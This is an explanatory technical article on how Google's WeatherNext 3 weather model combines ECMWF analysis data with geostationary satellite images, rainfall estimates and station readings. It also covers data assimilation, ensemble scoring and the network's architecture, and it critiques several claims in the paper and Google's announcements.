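# How WeatherNext 3 uses raw observations alongside analysis data

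## Observations, analysis and what AI weather models learned from before

WeatherNext 3 is a neural network from Google DeepMind and Google Research that forecasts global weather. Physics-based models solve equations for how air, heat and water move. WeatherNext 3 instead learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over a few hours. It predicts one such change after another to produce a 15-day forecast.

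Most global AI weather models before WeatherNext 3 learned only from analyses. An analysis is an estimate of the whole atmosphere on a regular grid, which a physics-based forecasting system computes from measurements. WeatherNext 3 still needs an analysis to start every forecast, but it also uses raw observations, which are measurements that no forecasting system has yet merged into an analysis. It takes in live images from geostationary satellites, each of which stays above one point on the equator, and it learned to predict weather-station readings and satellite-based rainfall. How much these observations can help depends on how the forecasting system produces an analysis and what information is lost in the process.

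Google announced the model on 3 September 2026 in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) published the paper that describes it, *WeatherNext 3*, as a preprint the same day. Google's developer guide gives August 2026 as the release date, but the dated announcement and paper are more reliable. A December 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's publications page has a slightly different abstract for the same paper, and one difference matters. According to the preprint's abstract, earlier AI models "cannot directly make use of observations". On the publications page, they "cannot make use of additional and more recent observations", which is narrower and more accurate because an analysis already contains many observations.

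On 12 May 2026 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the intergovernmental centre whose analyses WeatherNext 3 uses, switched to a new version of its forecasting system, Cycle 50r1. On 13 November the WeatherNext team publicly released two of the datasets behind its models, one of rainfall and one of satellite images, in Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026).

### What instruments measure

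A weather station measures temperature, humidity, pressure, wind and rainfall at one spot. Balloons carry small instrument packages called radiosondes, which radio back a profile of temperature, humidity and wind as they rise through the atmosphere. Aircraft report temperature and wind along their routes, and ships and buoys take roughly the same measurements at sea as stations do on land. Meteorologists call all of these in situ observations because the instrument sits in the air it measures.

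Satellites measure radiation, from which analysts must infer temperature and water vapour, as Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues explain in *From space to forecast*. Each gas absorbs and emits at its own wavelengths, so the strength of the signal at a given wavelength depends on how warm and moist certain layers of the atmosphere are. To estimate wind, analysts can track a cloud or a patch of water vapour from one image to the next, or bounce radar off the sea and observe how the ripples scatter it. Another technique, radio occultation, uses navigation signals that pass through the atmosphere on their way between two satellites. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on satellite data explains that the signal's path bends by an angle that depends on temperature and humidity.

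In situ readings are direct and detailed, but they are concentrated where people live and fly. Satellites also cover the oceans, deserts and poles. Their data need interpretation, and ECMWF uses the in situ readings to find and correct biases in them.

Local observations help a lot with a forecast for the next few hours but much less with one for day five, because the weather that reaches Ireland next week may now be a disturbance over the Pacific. A forecast model computes the future of each grid cell from that cell and its neighbours, so an error in one region spreads to others. The model also needs a number for every variable, at every grid point and every height, before it can take its first step. ECMWF's *Partnerships with space agencies* gives a rough estimate that without satellites, the range of useful forecasts might shrink by up to 24 hours in the northern hemisphere and up to 72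 hours in the southern. The south loses more because it has far fewer stations and balloons.

### How data assimilation works

No set of instruments measures the weather at every point on a model's grid, so forecasting centres such as ECMWF start with a forecast and correct it with observations. They call this data assimilation.

The system runs the physics model forward several hours from the previous analysis to produce a first guess. This first guess is complete, is consistent with the model's physics, and is already close to right in most places because it carries forward information from earlier observations.

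Meanwhile, about 800 million new observations arrive each day, according to ECMWF's *Observations*. After quality control, about 60 million of them, or fewer than 8%, are available for use in the forecasting system, though not all of these necessarily shape an analysis. The vast majority of the available observations come from satellites, and ECMWF handles data from around 90 satellite instruments.

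The system then sorts the observations by time. In *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling describe how ECMWF divides a 12-hour window into slots and treats all observations in the same slot as simultaneous. The new cycle shortened the slots from 30 minutes to 15, which makes the comparison between observations and the model more exact.

The model's first guess consists of temperatures and humidities, but the satellite measures radiation, so the two cannot be subtracted directly. Software called an observation operator therefore computes what the satellite would have measured if the first guess were true. The difference between that value and the real measurement is called the departure. New kinds of instrument need new operators, which is one reason useful data can take years to enter the system. ESA's *Assimilating EarthCARE into numerical weather prediction* (2026)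 reports that ECMWF recently began using cloud radar data from the EarthCARE satellite in its daily forecasts, making it the first global forecasting system to assimilate cloud radar data from space.

The last step is to decide how far to move. Take a single temperature. Call the first guess $x_b$, the observation $y$, and their typical squared errors $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_o^2$. If the errors are independent, the best compromise is

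$$x_a = x_b + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}\,(y - x_b).$$

Suppose the first guess is 10 °C with a squared error of 1, and a thermometer reads 13 °C with a squared error of 2 (a point reading can be a poor guide to a whole grid cell). The weight is 1/3, so the analysis moves a third of the way from the first guess to the reading, to 11 °C.

ECMWF has to do this for the entire atmosphere at once, and since 1997 it has done so with a method called four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var. In its basic form the method looks for the starting state $x_0$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

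$$J(x_0) = (x_0-x_b)^{T}B^{-1}(x_0-x_b) + \sum_k \big(y_k - H_k(M_k(x_0))\big)^{T}R_k^{-1}\big(y_k - H_k(M_k(x_0))\big).$$

The first term grows as the state moves away from the first guess, and the second grows as it fits the observations $y_k$ in each time slot $k$ less closely. $M_k$ runs the model forward to that slot, $H_k$ is the observation operator, and the matrices $B$ and $R_k$ hold the expected errors, like the two variances above. (ECMWF's current version also allows for errors in the model itself.) Because the cost includes $M_k$, the corrected state has to evolve in a physically plausible way to match all the observations across the window. If a band of moisture shifts between two satellite images, the only way to match both may be to change the wind, so humidity data also improve the wind field.

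The resulting state is the analysis. The next forecast starts from it, and a short forecast from it becomes the next first guess. The analysis stays close to the observations where they are plentiful and precise. Where they are sparse, or where the system gives them little weight, it is mostly a short model forecast, including any faults the model has.

### Reanalysis and operational analysis

The same procedure yields two products that serve different purposes.

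A reanalysis runs one fixed version of the system over past decades, so changes in the record reflect changes in the weather or the observing network rather than software upgrades. ERA5, ECMWF's current global reanalysis, uses Cycle 41r2 throughout. WeatherNext 3 trains on ERA5 data from 1959 to 2015. ERA5 comes out days behind real time, so it cannot provide the starting conditions for a live forecast. ECMWF is producing a successor, ERA6.

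The centre computes an operational analysis for the current day with the newest version of its system, so the analysis's behaviour changes with every upgrade. Google uses the one from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution system, on a grid as fine as 0.1° (about 11 km at the equator), compared with 0.25° for ERA5. With Cycle 50r1, ECMWF began calling that data stream the "ENS control", because the single high-resolution forecast and the unperturbed member of its ensemble had already become identical. Rasp and colleagues still call it HRES, as do most people who work with the archive.

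ERA5 is used for training, while HRES is used for both training and live forecasts. WeatherNext 3 trains on HRES data from 2016 onward, and HRES is the only analysis it trains on at 0.1°.

GraphCast, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, the earlier Google models in this line, followed the same approach using analysis data alone. The one exception was WeatherNext 2, which also learned from historical records of tropical cyclones. Each model trained mainly on ERA5. For a live forecast, the models started from the latest HRES analysis and stepped forward. Because HRES analyses differ slightly from ERA5, the versions meant for live use were trained further on recent HRES analyses. According to Google's own summary, GraphCast (2023) did better than ECMWF's HRES forecast in over 90% of the cases and variables tested, GenCast did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on over 96% of targets, and WeatherNext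 2 improved on GenCast by around 10–20%.

A delay in producing an analysis hurts the start of a live forecast, but it doesn't make the analysis less useful for training. A temperature field from March 1995 is equally useful whether ECMWF took three hours or three years to compute it. Google mixes up the two kinds of analysis in its announcement, where it says that most AI models train on data from physics models that "carry a six-hour data lag", and that the lag can cause biases in rain or surface temperature. Bias in the training data comes from the model's physics and from sparse observations, and it would still be there if every analysis arrived instantly.

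### Three complaints about analysis data

Rasp and colleagues give three separate reasons for wanting more than analysis data: analyses have known biases, they are old by the time anyone can use them, and they lose information from some satellites. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

The complaint about bias is strongest for rain. In *An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring*, Lavers, Simmons and colleagues (2022) compared ERA5 with 24-hour rainfall totals at 5,637 stations from 2001 to 2020. ERA5 was generally too wet, and its errors were largest in the tropics and smallest in winter outside the tropics. It generally got the location and pattern of extreme events right but could not reproduce the highest totals. They advised trusting ERA5 rainfall mostly outside the tropics.

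A follow-up paper, *An improved estimate of daily precipitation from the ERA5 reanalysis* (Lavers, Hersbach and colleagues, 2023), helps to explain why. It points out that ERA5's rainfall is, strictly speaking, not part of the analysis, because an analysis describes an instant and rain builds up over time. ERA5 instead starts a short forecast from the analysis and adds up the rain that the model produces. The only rain-gauge readings it assimilates come from a combined radar and gauge product, used over the eastern United States since 2009. An AI model that learns rain from ERA5 is therefore learning from rain simulated by a physics model.

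To reduce the error, the same team took rain from inside the 4D-Var window, where observations hold the model closer to reality, and checked it at the same 5,637 stations. The typical error (root mean square) fell at 87.5% of them, and by 2.6% on average over all stations. At 64.3% of stations, the system also turned heavy rain into light rain less often. But on dry days the new estimate did worse at 73.6% of stations, because it produced drizzle that nobody observed. Pulling the model towards observations of variables other than rain reduced the random error but left a bias in place or made it worse. This is a decent argument for training on rainfall measurements, or on estimates closer to them.

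The evidence on surface temperature is thinner. Rasp and colleagues cite *Global-scale ERA5 product precipitation and temperature evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compared about 70 years of monthly ERA5 data with CRU TS, a gridded dataset built from station records. It found good agreement in most regions, weaker agreement where stations are few, and better results for temperature than for rain. It also reports a pattern of warmer temperatures in the north and colder ones in the south. This pattern probably reflects the ordinary seasons rather than a bias in ERA5, because the paper mentions it alongside a statistical method that extracts the dominant patterns in a dataset and says the typical patterns occur in January and July. Monthly averages on a grid are also a coarse test for a model that aims to forecast the temperature in a particular valley at 3 pm.

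ECMWF's own account of its operational system gives better evidence on temperature. Polichtchouk and colleagues report that Cycle 50r1 made forecasts of 2-metre temperature in the tropics 1–2% worse, because a shift in bias left the air over land slightly colder than observed. These figures are for forecasts, but forecasts supply the first guess for each analysis. The example also shows that biases change with upgrades, so a network trained on several years of HRES data learns from a mixture of them.

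The second complaint is that analyses are out of date by the time they are available. Each global analysis takes in observations made up to 3 hours after the time it describes, and ECMWF then needs about 3 more hours to produce and publish it, so it is about 6 hours old when it comes out. Because the next one follows 6 hours later, Rasp and colleagues calculate that the latest available analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old.

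The third complaint needs correcting. Rasp and colleagues write that some observations, such as those from geostationary satellites, are "only indirectly assimilated", with a loss of information. The article they cite, by Lean and Bormann, is about atmospheric motion vectors, which are wind estimates made by tracking clouds or water vapour through a series of images. This use is indirect, since the images themselves never enter the system, but it is also extensive. While the wind satellite Aeolus was still flying, Meteorological Technology International reported that ECMWF used such winds from five geostationary and nine polar-orbiting satellites.

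But ECMWF's present system also assimilates geostationary measurements directly, so "only indirectly" is wrong. *Benefits of assimilating clear-sky GEO radiances at higher spatial and temporal density*, by Schröttle, Lupu and colleagues, describes how infrared radiation measured by the Meteosat, GOES and Himawari satellites is fed directly into 4D-Var every hour.

Some information is still lost, as the same article shows. ECMWF uses these infrared data only where the sky is clear, so it discards the scenes with clouds and rain. It also thins the data, keeping one observation every 75 km (every 125 km before Cycle 50r1), although the satellites resolve structures down to 1 km and provide updates every 10 minutes. At the equator, a square 75 km on a side covers about 45 cells of the 0.1° grid used for WeatherNext 3's satellite inputs. The use of visible light is less advanced. ECMWF has described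 its work on visible and near-infrared measurements as opening up parts of the spectrum that forecasting systems could not previously use.

Schröttle and colleagues have some evidence that the discarded data matter for forecasts. They ran ECMWF's system at its full 9 km resolution for 1 December 2022 to 15 January 2023, once with the 125 km spacing and once with 75 km. The denser data improved temperature, humidity and wind forecasts up to five days ahead, mostly in the southern hemisphere. Using images every 30 minutes instead of every hour also helped, especially with wind. The trial covered only six weeks of one season, and they measured the errors against ECMWF's own analysis, which tends to favour the system. Still, if a modest increase in density measurably improves a system this mature, the discarded data probably contain more useful information. A neural network may also be able to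 use cloudy images more easily than 4D-Var, since it can learn the relation between cloud and weather from examples and needs no hand-built operator.

Analysis data is still good to learn from. Rasp and colleagues call physics-based analyses "an uninterrupted, dense dataset perfect for training AI models" and credit ERA5 with much of the field's rapid progress. An analysis has a value for every variable at every grid point and time step, for decades, including quantities that hardly any instrument measures, such as the slow vertical motion of air. The physics model also keeps its winds, temperatures and pressures consistent with one another. Raw observations lack this coverage and consistency. A geostationary image shows a good deal about cloud tops and moisture but little about the air beneath thick cloud, and it doesn't cover the poles. Most of the planet has no weather stations. Some groups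 have still built models that use no analysis data. Google chose to keep analysis as the main source and add observations where it is weakest, which seems sensible for rain, given the evidence, and more speculative for temperature.

### How forecasters score an ensemble

Whether observations actually improve the forecasts is a question about scores, and two of them do most of the work. Both apply to ensembles.

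An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts for the same period, and their spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, has 50 members with small changes to the starting state and the model physics, plus one unperturbed control. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, also has 50 members and one control. WeatherNext 3 produces 64 members by feeding random noise into the network.

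The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole set against what happened. For members $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and an observed value $y$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|x_i-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|x_i-x_j|.$$

The first part is the average distance from the members to the truth. The second part lowers the score as the members spread further apart. A lower score is better, and the score has the same units as the variable.

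If three members predict 14, 16 and 18 °C and the thermometer shows 17 °C, their distances from the truth are 3, 1 and 1 °C, which average 1.67 °C. The members differ from each other by 2, 4 and 2 °C. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 16, which divided by 18 gives 0.89. The CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 °C.

If all three members instead forecast 16 °C, the spread term is zero and the CRPS is 1.00 °C, which is the plain error of a single forecast. The earlier ensemble also averaged 16 °C but scored better because its members differed. An ensemble scores best when its spread matches its real uncertainty, so members spread too widely, at 8, 16 and 24 °C, would score worse, at 2.11 °C.

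The formula above slightly penalises ensembles for being small. A "fair" version replaces $2m^2$ with $2m(m-1)$, which estimates the score of an infinitely large ensemble. In the three-member example it would cut the CRPS from 0.78 to 0.33 °C, but with around 50 members the two versions nearly agree. Rasp and colleagues use the ordinary version for WeatherNext 3 because users receive a finite ensemble. They use the fair version for ENS at 0.1° resolution, where they had downloaded only 48 members, and this slightly favours ENS.

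The Brier score handles yes-or-no events, such as more than 1 mm of rain in six hours. With $p_k$ as the forecast probability on occasion $k$, and $o_k$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(p_k-o_k)^2.$$

If 48 of 64 members have more than 1 mm of rain, the forecast probability is 0.75. The Brier score is then 0.0625 if more than 1 mm falls and 0.5625 if it doesn't. Lower is again better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all possible thresholds.

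Both scores compare the forecast with a chosen reference value $y$. If $y$ comes from the HRES analysis, the scores don't penalize a model for copying a bias in HRES. If $y$ comes from a rain gauge or a thermometer, that bias worsens the scores, but so do the instrument's noise and the difference between one point on the ground and the average over a grid cell. A model can therefore score much better on one kind of test than on the other.

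## Which data WeatherNext 3 reads and which it learns to predict

Every WeatherNext 3 forecast starts from two analysis frames six hours apart, plus satellite images. The model therefore uses observations alongside reanalysis, not instead of it. Google's developer guide comes close to suggesting otherwise with the phrase "Instead of training exclusively on reanalysis grids", which is true only because of the word "exclusively". The same guide lists ERA5 among the training data and the HRES analysis among the inputs. Its phrase "live satellite assimilation" is also loose, because data assimilation produces a corrected analysis, whereas WeatherNext 3 goes straight from an older analysis and newer images to a forecast.

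### Inputs and targets

For example, a forecast with an official start time of 06 UTC uses the HRES analyses for 00 and 06 UTC and twelve hourly satellite images, from 00 to 11 UTC. The images run five hours past the start time because they arrive much sooner than the analysis.

Google starts a forecast every hour, but the HRES analyses are six hours apart. For 20 of the 24 starts each day, the network therefore receives a short physics-based forecast from HRES in place of an analysis. A forecast starting at 09 UTC, for example, uses the fields that HRES predicted three hours ahead from its 06 UTC analysis. Rasp and colleagues call the combined series of analyses and one- to five-hour forecasts HRES-fc0-5.

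Each frame contains six quantities at 13 pressure levels, from near the ground to a height of about 20 km: temperature, humidity, the height of the pressure surface, two components of horizontal wind, and vertical motion. It also contains 12 fields at or near the surface or for the whole air column, including temperature and dewpoint at 2 metres, wind at 10 and 100 metres, sea-level pressure and cloud cover. Dewpoint is a measure of humidity, the temperature at which the air would become saturated. These 12 fields are on a 0.1° grid, while the upper-air fields are on a 0.25° grid.

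Most of the input values are satellite data. The 0.1° grid has about 6.5 million points, so twelve images with 11 channels each contain roughly 850 million values, compared with about 340 million in the two analysis frames. But these counts are a poor guide to usefulness, because successive images repeat much of the same information and none of them contains wind or pressure values.

The table below summarizes the paper's list of datasets. The years are for the model now in operation, which was trained on data through 30 June 2026. For the tests on 2024, Rasp and colleagues used a version trained on data through the end of 2023.

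| Dataset | Years | Resolution | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 reanalysis | 1959–2015 | 0.25°; 6-hourly, some targets hourly | Input and target, in training only |
| HRES-fc0-5 | 2016–2026 | 0.25°, surface fields also 0.1°; 6-hourly, some targets hourly | Input and target |
| Geostationary mosaic | 2016–2026 | 0.1°, hourly | Input and target |
| PARDIG rainfall | 1999–2026 | 0.1°, hourly | Target; missing when a live forecast starts |
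| IMERG Final rainfall | 2000–September 2025 | 0.1°, hourly | Target; missing when a live forecast starts |
| Station, ship and buoy readings | 2016–2026 | Single points, hourly | Target |
| Tropical cyclone records | 1979–2026 | 0.25°, 6-hourly | Target |
| Land–sea mask, terrain height, time of day and year, incoming sunlight | Fixed or calculated | 0.25° and 0.1° | Input |

The satellite images are both input and target because the model forecasts in six-hour steps, and each step needs images from the previous steps. Observed images don't exist for future times, so the model has to predict them and use its predictions as input for later steps.

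Station readings influence the network during training, but no thermometer reading goes directly into a live forecast. If a station is 3 °C colder this morning than the model predicted, that reading can affect the next forecast only if ECMWF has used it in an analysis.

The two rainfall datasets are targets that the network can also read as inputs. IMERG is NASA's global satellite estimate of rain and snow, and PARDIG is Google's own estimate, produced by an AI model trained on radar measurements made in space. The paper's main table lists both only as targets, but according to the appendix, the network can also take in recent rainfall. When a live forecast starts, those inputs are blank because neither product is ready in time. After the first step, the network uses its own rainfall predictions as inputs. The "Final" version of IMERG was available only up to September 2025 when Rasp and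 colleagues wrote, because NASA was changing to a new version. PARDIG is much faster. Shalev, Rasp and colleagues (2026), in *PARDIG*, put the delay of its near-real-time version at 2 to 8 hours, compared with about one hour for the satellite mosaic.

Analysis data also supply four targets that are not in the analysis input: total precipitation and three measures of sunlight reaching the ground. The forecasts for one of these measures, direct sunlight under a clear sky, were much worse than Rasp and colleagues expected, so Google does not release them.

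The satellite mosaic covers none of the 57 years of training data that come from ERA5. Google fills the satellite channels for those years with their average values, so the network has more than six decades of weather from which to learn how the atmosphere evolves, but only about ten and a half years from which to learn how to use satellite images. There is even less training data from Cycle 50r1, ECMWF's newest system. Google added the system's experimental output from 20 January 2026 up to the switch in May, which brings the total to a little over five months.

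### The geostationary mosaic

One geostationary satellite can view only about a third of the globe, so Google stitches together images from several. The method comes from *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for predicting rain over the next few hours.

The live mosaic uses GOES-18 and GOES-19 for the Americas and the eastern Pacific, Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11 for Europe, Africa and the Indian Ocean, and Himawari-8 and Himawari-9 for East Asia and the western Pacific. Google DeepMind's product page gives the number of satellites as five, not six, probably because Himawari-8 is the backup for Himawari-9.

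Each of the 11 channels records radiation around one wavelength. The first three measure reflected sunlight and go dark at night. The channel at 3.83 µm measures a mixture of sunlight and heat by day. The channels from 6.20 µm upward measure heat that the ground, clouds and air give off, so they work day and night.

| Wavelength (µm) | What it mainly reveals |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | Cloud, snow and ground in red light |
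| 0.863 | Vegetation, and the boundary between land and water |
| 1.61 | Snow and ice, which look dark, against bright liquid cloud |
| 3.83 | Fog and low cloud at night; fires |
| 6.20 | Water vapour high in the troposphere |
| 7.33 | Water vapour lower down |
| 8.59 | Whether cloud tops are ice or liquid |
| 9.62 | Ozone |
| 11.20 | Temperature of the ground or the cloud top |
| 12.40 | The same, with more absorption by moist air near the ground |
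| 13.30 | Height of cloud tops, through absorption by carbon dioxide |

Much of the information comes from differences between channels. Clear air lets most radiation at 11.20 µm through, so that channel gives the temperature of the surface or cloud below, and a very cold reading usually means a tall cloud. Moist air absorbs more at 12.40 µm, so a gap between the two readings under a clear sky suggests humid air near the ground. Successive images also show how clouds develop. A cloud top that cools quickly from one hour to the next is rising, and heavy rain may soon fall beneath it. Such a storm can form and die out between one six-hourly analysis and the next.

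The satellites could supply more channels than these. The current GOES imager has 16, according to *Geostationary*, an online guide to satellite instruments. WeatherNext 3 has no counterpart to the blue, cirrus and cloud-particle bands listed on the *GOES-East* page of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Google probably chose the channels that all the satellites share, since the imager on Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11 has 11 narrow channels at about the same wavelengths as WeatherNext 3's.

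Coverage has also changed over time because the archive, which starts in 2016, spans several generations of instruments. The GOES satellites in service that year had only five-channel imagers, so the earliest images of the Americas cannot contain real measurements in all 11 channels.

Like Google's mosaic, NOAA's *Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery* is hourly and combines data from five satellites. Its resolution is much finer, at about 3 km, so one 0.1° cell in Google's mosaic covers the area of about 14 NOAA pixels at the equator. But NOAA's mosaic has only four channels, stops at 60° north and south, and arrives two to three hours late. WeatherNext 3 therefore gets less detail about the shape of individual clouds, but more information about what they consist of, with a shorter delay.

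Other researchers can now use this mosaic too, because Google DeepMind released it in November under the name SatWeave, with a historical archive and a near-real-time stream. Shalev and colleagues confirm that WeatherNext 3 used SatWeave, but the public version has 17 channels and the model uses only 11. The public archive has an image every 30 minutes for 2016 to 2025 and every hour from 2026, whereas WeatherNext 3 uses hourly images throughout. Google's rainfall model uses the half-hourly images and, like WeatherNext 3, only 11 of the channels.

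The release makes it easier for outsiders to train a forecast model with and without the images and measure how much the images contribute.

### Readings from stations, ships and buoys

The surface readings come from three collections. METAR contains weather reports from roughly 5,000 stations, in the format airports use. Mesonet combines dense regional networks, mainly in Europe and North America, and had roughly 15,000 stations in 2024. ICOADS contains measurements from ships and buoys, averaging about 3,000 an hour in 2024.

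The network learns from these readings to predict temperature and dewpoint at 2 metres. Rasp and colleagues used the wind readings only for testing, so WeatherNext 3's wind forecasts come entirely from analysis data and satellite images.

About three quarters of the land stations belong to Mesonet, so most of what the model learns about local temperature comes from two wealthy, mostly temperate continents. A map of the readings for one hour in January 2024 has large gaps elsewhere. Ocean readings are sparse and come from wherever ships and buoys happen to be.

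The paper is inconsistent about which of these data were used for training. The main text includes all three collections in the training set, but the appendix's list of training stages mentions only METAR. "METAR" is probably shorthand for all three here, because Rasp and colleagues held some Mesonet stations out of training, which would be pointless if they had trained on none of them. The network's input also indicates whether each reading comes from land or sea, and only ICOADS includes ships and buoys. If the list is literally correct, though, the model learned local temperature only from airports, which tend to be flat and open.

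The start date of the station data also differs between the text (June 2001) and the main table (2016). The table's date is more likely to be the one used in training, because the network trains on station data only in the last stages, together with 0.1° data that begin in 2016.

Rasp and colleagues held out a random 5% of the METAR and Mesonet stations, about 250 airports and 750 other stations, to test the model at places it had not trained on. They held out the same stations every year so that the network could not learn a test station's usual conditions from its earlier readings. Because the stations were chosen at random, most are in areas with many stations, often near ones used in training. Good results at these stations are therefore decent evidence that the model works in an unmonitored valley in Austria, but much weaker evidence that it works in one in Bolivia.

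### How raw the observations are

The paper's title uses the word "raw", and Google's product page describes the model as drawing "directly from raw satellite imagery". "Raw" is mostly accurate for the satellite data. Google moves the images from each satellite's own grid onto a shared 0.1° grid and merges them, which loses some detail, but the values are still measured radiation that no physics model has turned into temperatures or winds. The same satellites also contribute to ECMWF's analysis, so some of their information enters WeatherNext 3 both directly and through the analysis.

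The rainfall data are estimates rather than raw observations. NASA computes IMERG from microwave and infrared measurements and calibrates the Final version against rain gauges. PARDIG is the output of another neural network, whose inputs include ECMWF analysis fields. Both are closer to measured rain than ERA5's simulated rain.

Rasp and colleagues filtered the raw station data. For METAR and Mesonet, they used the quality flags that come with the data. ICOADS had no such flags and contained obvious errors, so they discarded temperatures and dewpoints below −20 °C or above 40 °C. The lower limit is rather high, because real winter temperatures over Arctic sea ice often fall below it.

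They then removed every temperature or dewpoint in the three collections that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C. This is a sensible way to catch a broken thermometer or a wrong location, and forecasting centres also reject observations that are too far from their first guess. But the check also removes the cases where ERA5 is most wrong, and one reason to train on stations is that analysis data can be wrong about surface temperature.

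Suppose cold air collects in a mountain valley on a clear winter night, and the thermometer there correctly shows −15 °C. ERA5, whose grid cells are about 28 km wide, blends the valley with the slopes around it and gives −8 °C. The difference is 7 °C, so the check removes the reading, and the network never trains on this kind of ERA5 error.

Height can cause the same problem. Air cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude, so a station 800 metres above the average height of its grid cell will usually be about 5 °C colder than ERA5, even if ERA5 is accurate. Rasp and colleagues correct for height when they score coarse forecasts against stations, but mention no correction for this check. Without one, the check would remove many good readings from mountain stations.

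Rasp and colleagues apply the filter only in training, so it does not inflate the test results. The test data pass through only the ordinary quality flags and still include the nights when ERA5 was 7 °C off. The filter probably makes the model somewhat worse at local extremes than it could be, and any such loss will show in the test results.

Rasp and colleagues departed further from raw data by adding "pseudo-stations". For each hour, they picked 2,000 random locations and filled in the temperature and dewpoint from ERA5 or HRES-fc0-5, as if a station there had reported them. They did this because, when Google first trained on stations, the predictions had strong biases in places with few readings, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas. The model had learned how local temperature relates to the wider weather from airports and regional station networks, and it was applying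 that relationship to very different places.

These made-up stations are about 8% of the surface data if all three collections went into training, and nearly 30% if only METAR did. They greatly reduced the biases and did not make the predictions worse at the held-out stations. The quality of the forecasts in the empty regions is still uncertain, because there are hardly any thermometers there to check against. Less bias may mostly mean closer agreement with the analysis.

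The training data behind a "station" forecast therefore varies by location. The network has learned mostly from thermometers in Germany, but for a remote part of the Himalayas it has learned mostly from analysis values, along with whatever carries over from stations elsewhere. Even with the pseudo-stations, Rasp and colleagues describe the station forecasts for Antarctica as badly constrained for lack of observations.

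## How one network learns from grids, satellite images and stations

WeatherNext 3 combines values on a 0.25° grid, values on a 0.1° grid, and readings from scattered stations. The network converts the two grids into one internal description of the atmosphere, predicts how that description will change over six hours, and converts the result back into maps. A separate branch, trained on the station readings, converts the same result into temperatures at single points.

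### One six-hour step

For a forecast that starts at 06 UTC, the network uses the analyses for 00 and 06 UTC to predict the hours from 07 to 12 UTC. It then predicts 13 to 18 UTC from the 06 UTC analysis and its own prediction for 12 UTC, which it uses in place of an analysis. Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast.

Rasp and colleagues write this as a product of probabilities. If $W_{(a,b]}$ is the weather between times $a$ and $b$, $\Delta$ is six hours and $K$ is the number of steps, then

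$$p\big(W_{(0,K\Delta]}\mid W_{\le 0}\big)=\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}p\big(W_{(k\Delta,(k+1)\Delta]}\mid W_{((k-2)\Delta,(k-1)\Delta]},\,W_{((k-1)\Delta,k\Delta]}\big).$$

The probability of a sequence of weather is the probability of the first six hours given the 12 hours before them, times the probability of the next six hours given the 12 hours before those, and so on. This assumes that older weather adds nothing to what the last 12 hours show. One frame would be enough if it described the atmosphere completely, but it contains only some variables at some heights. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that two frames worked better than one for this reason.

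Each step consists of encoding, processing and decoding. Each grid has its own encoder. The coarse grid has about 1 million points and carries every gridded variable, including 0.25° copies of the satellite images and rainfall. The fine grid carries only the surface fields, satellite images and rainfall. At every point, a small network turns the local values into a list of 1,024 numbers. A graph neural network, which passes information along links between points, then gathers these lists onto a mesh of 40,962 points. Both encoders use the same mesh, and the model adds their results.

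The mesh comes from Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*. They started with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, and split every triangle into four, repeating this step six times. The resulting mesh points are almost evenly spaced, a little over 100 km apart, whereas points on a latitude–longitude grid get closer together near the poles. The fine grid has about 160 points for each mesh point.

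A graph transformer with 32 layers does the processing on the mesh. In each layer, every mesh point updates its list using the lists of the points around it, and the network learns which of those points to weight most heavily. After many layers, a disturbance over the Atlantic can affect the prediction for Ireland.

A mesh this coarse can hold little detail about individual valleys and showers, so the encoders also keep a list for every grid point. The decoder adds the mesh's result to this list. Local detail can therefore bypass the mesh, while broad weather patterns go through it.

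Small networks called output heads then convert the combined lists into physical values. They produce all six hours at once by treating each hour as a separate variable, whereas WeatherNext 2 needed a second network to fill in the hours. For most variables that are both input and output, the heads predict the change since the last input frame, but for satellite images they predict the full values.

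### Why the network predicts satellite images

Google does not list predicted satellite images among the forecast data it distributes. The network needs them for its own later steps.

Between steps, the network discards its internal lists and keeps only what it has predicted. Suppose the 11 UTC image shows a young storm that is too small to stand out in the analysis fields. If the network predicted only analysis fields, it would lose the storm unless it could express it through temperature, humidity and wind. Because it also predicts images, it can carry the cloud itself into the next step. Rasp and colleagues say they feed the images back for this reason, but they report no experiment without the feedback, so nobody outside Google can tell how much it helps.

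Only the first two steps of a forecast use real images as input, and every later step uses twelve predicted ones. For the 06 UTC forecast, the first step uses twelve real images. The second uses the last six of those, for 06 to 11 UTC, and six predicted ones, for 12 to 17 UTC.

For its first five hours, the first step partly estimates weather that a satellite has already photographed. When it predicts rain for 09 UTC, for example, its inputs include the real 09 UTC image.

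Feeding predictions back into the model can also make errors grow. Google noticed that some pixels became less and less realistic as a forecast went on, and traced the problem to variables with natural limits, such as cloud cover. Before each new step, the model now keeps cloud cover between 0 and 1 and stops humidity, sunlight and rainfall from going negative.

### How noise produces 64 forecasts

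All 64 ensemble members start from the same analysis frames and images. They differ because the network receives new random numbers for each member at each step. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, by contrast, also varies the starting state. In WeatherNext 3, the random numbers have to account for both errors in the analysis and the unpredictability of the weather.

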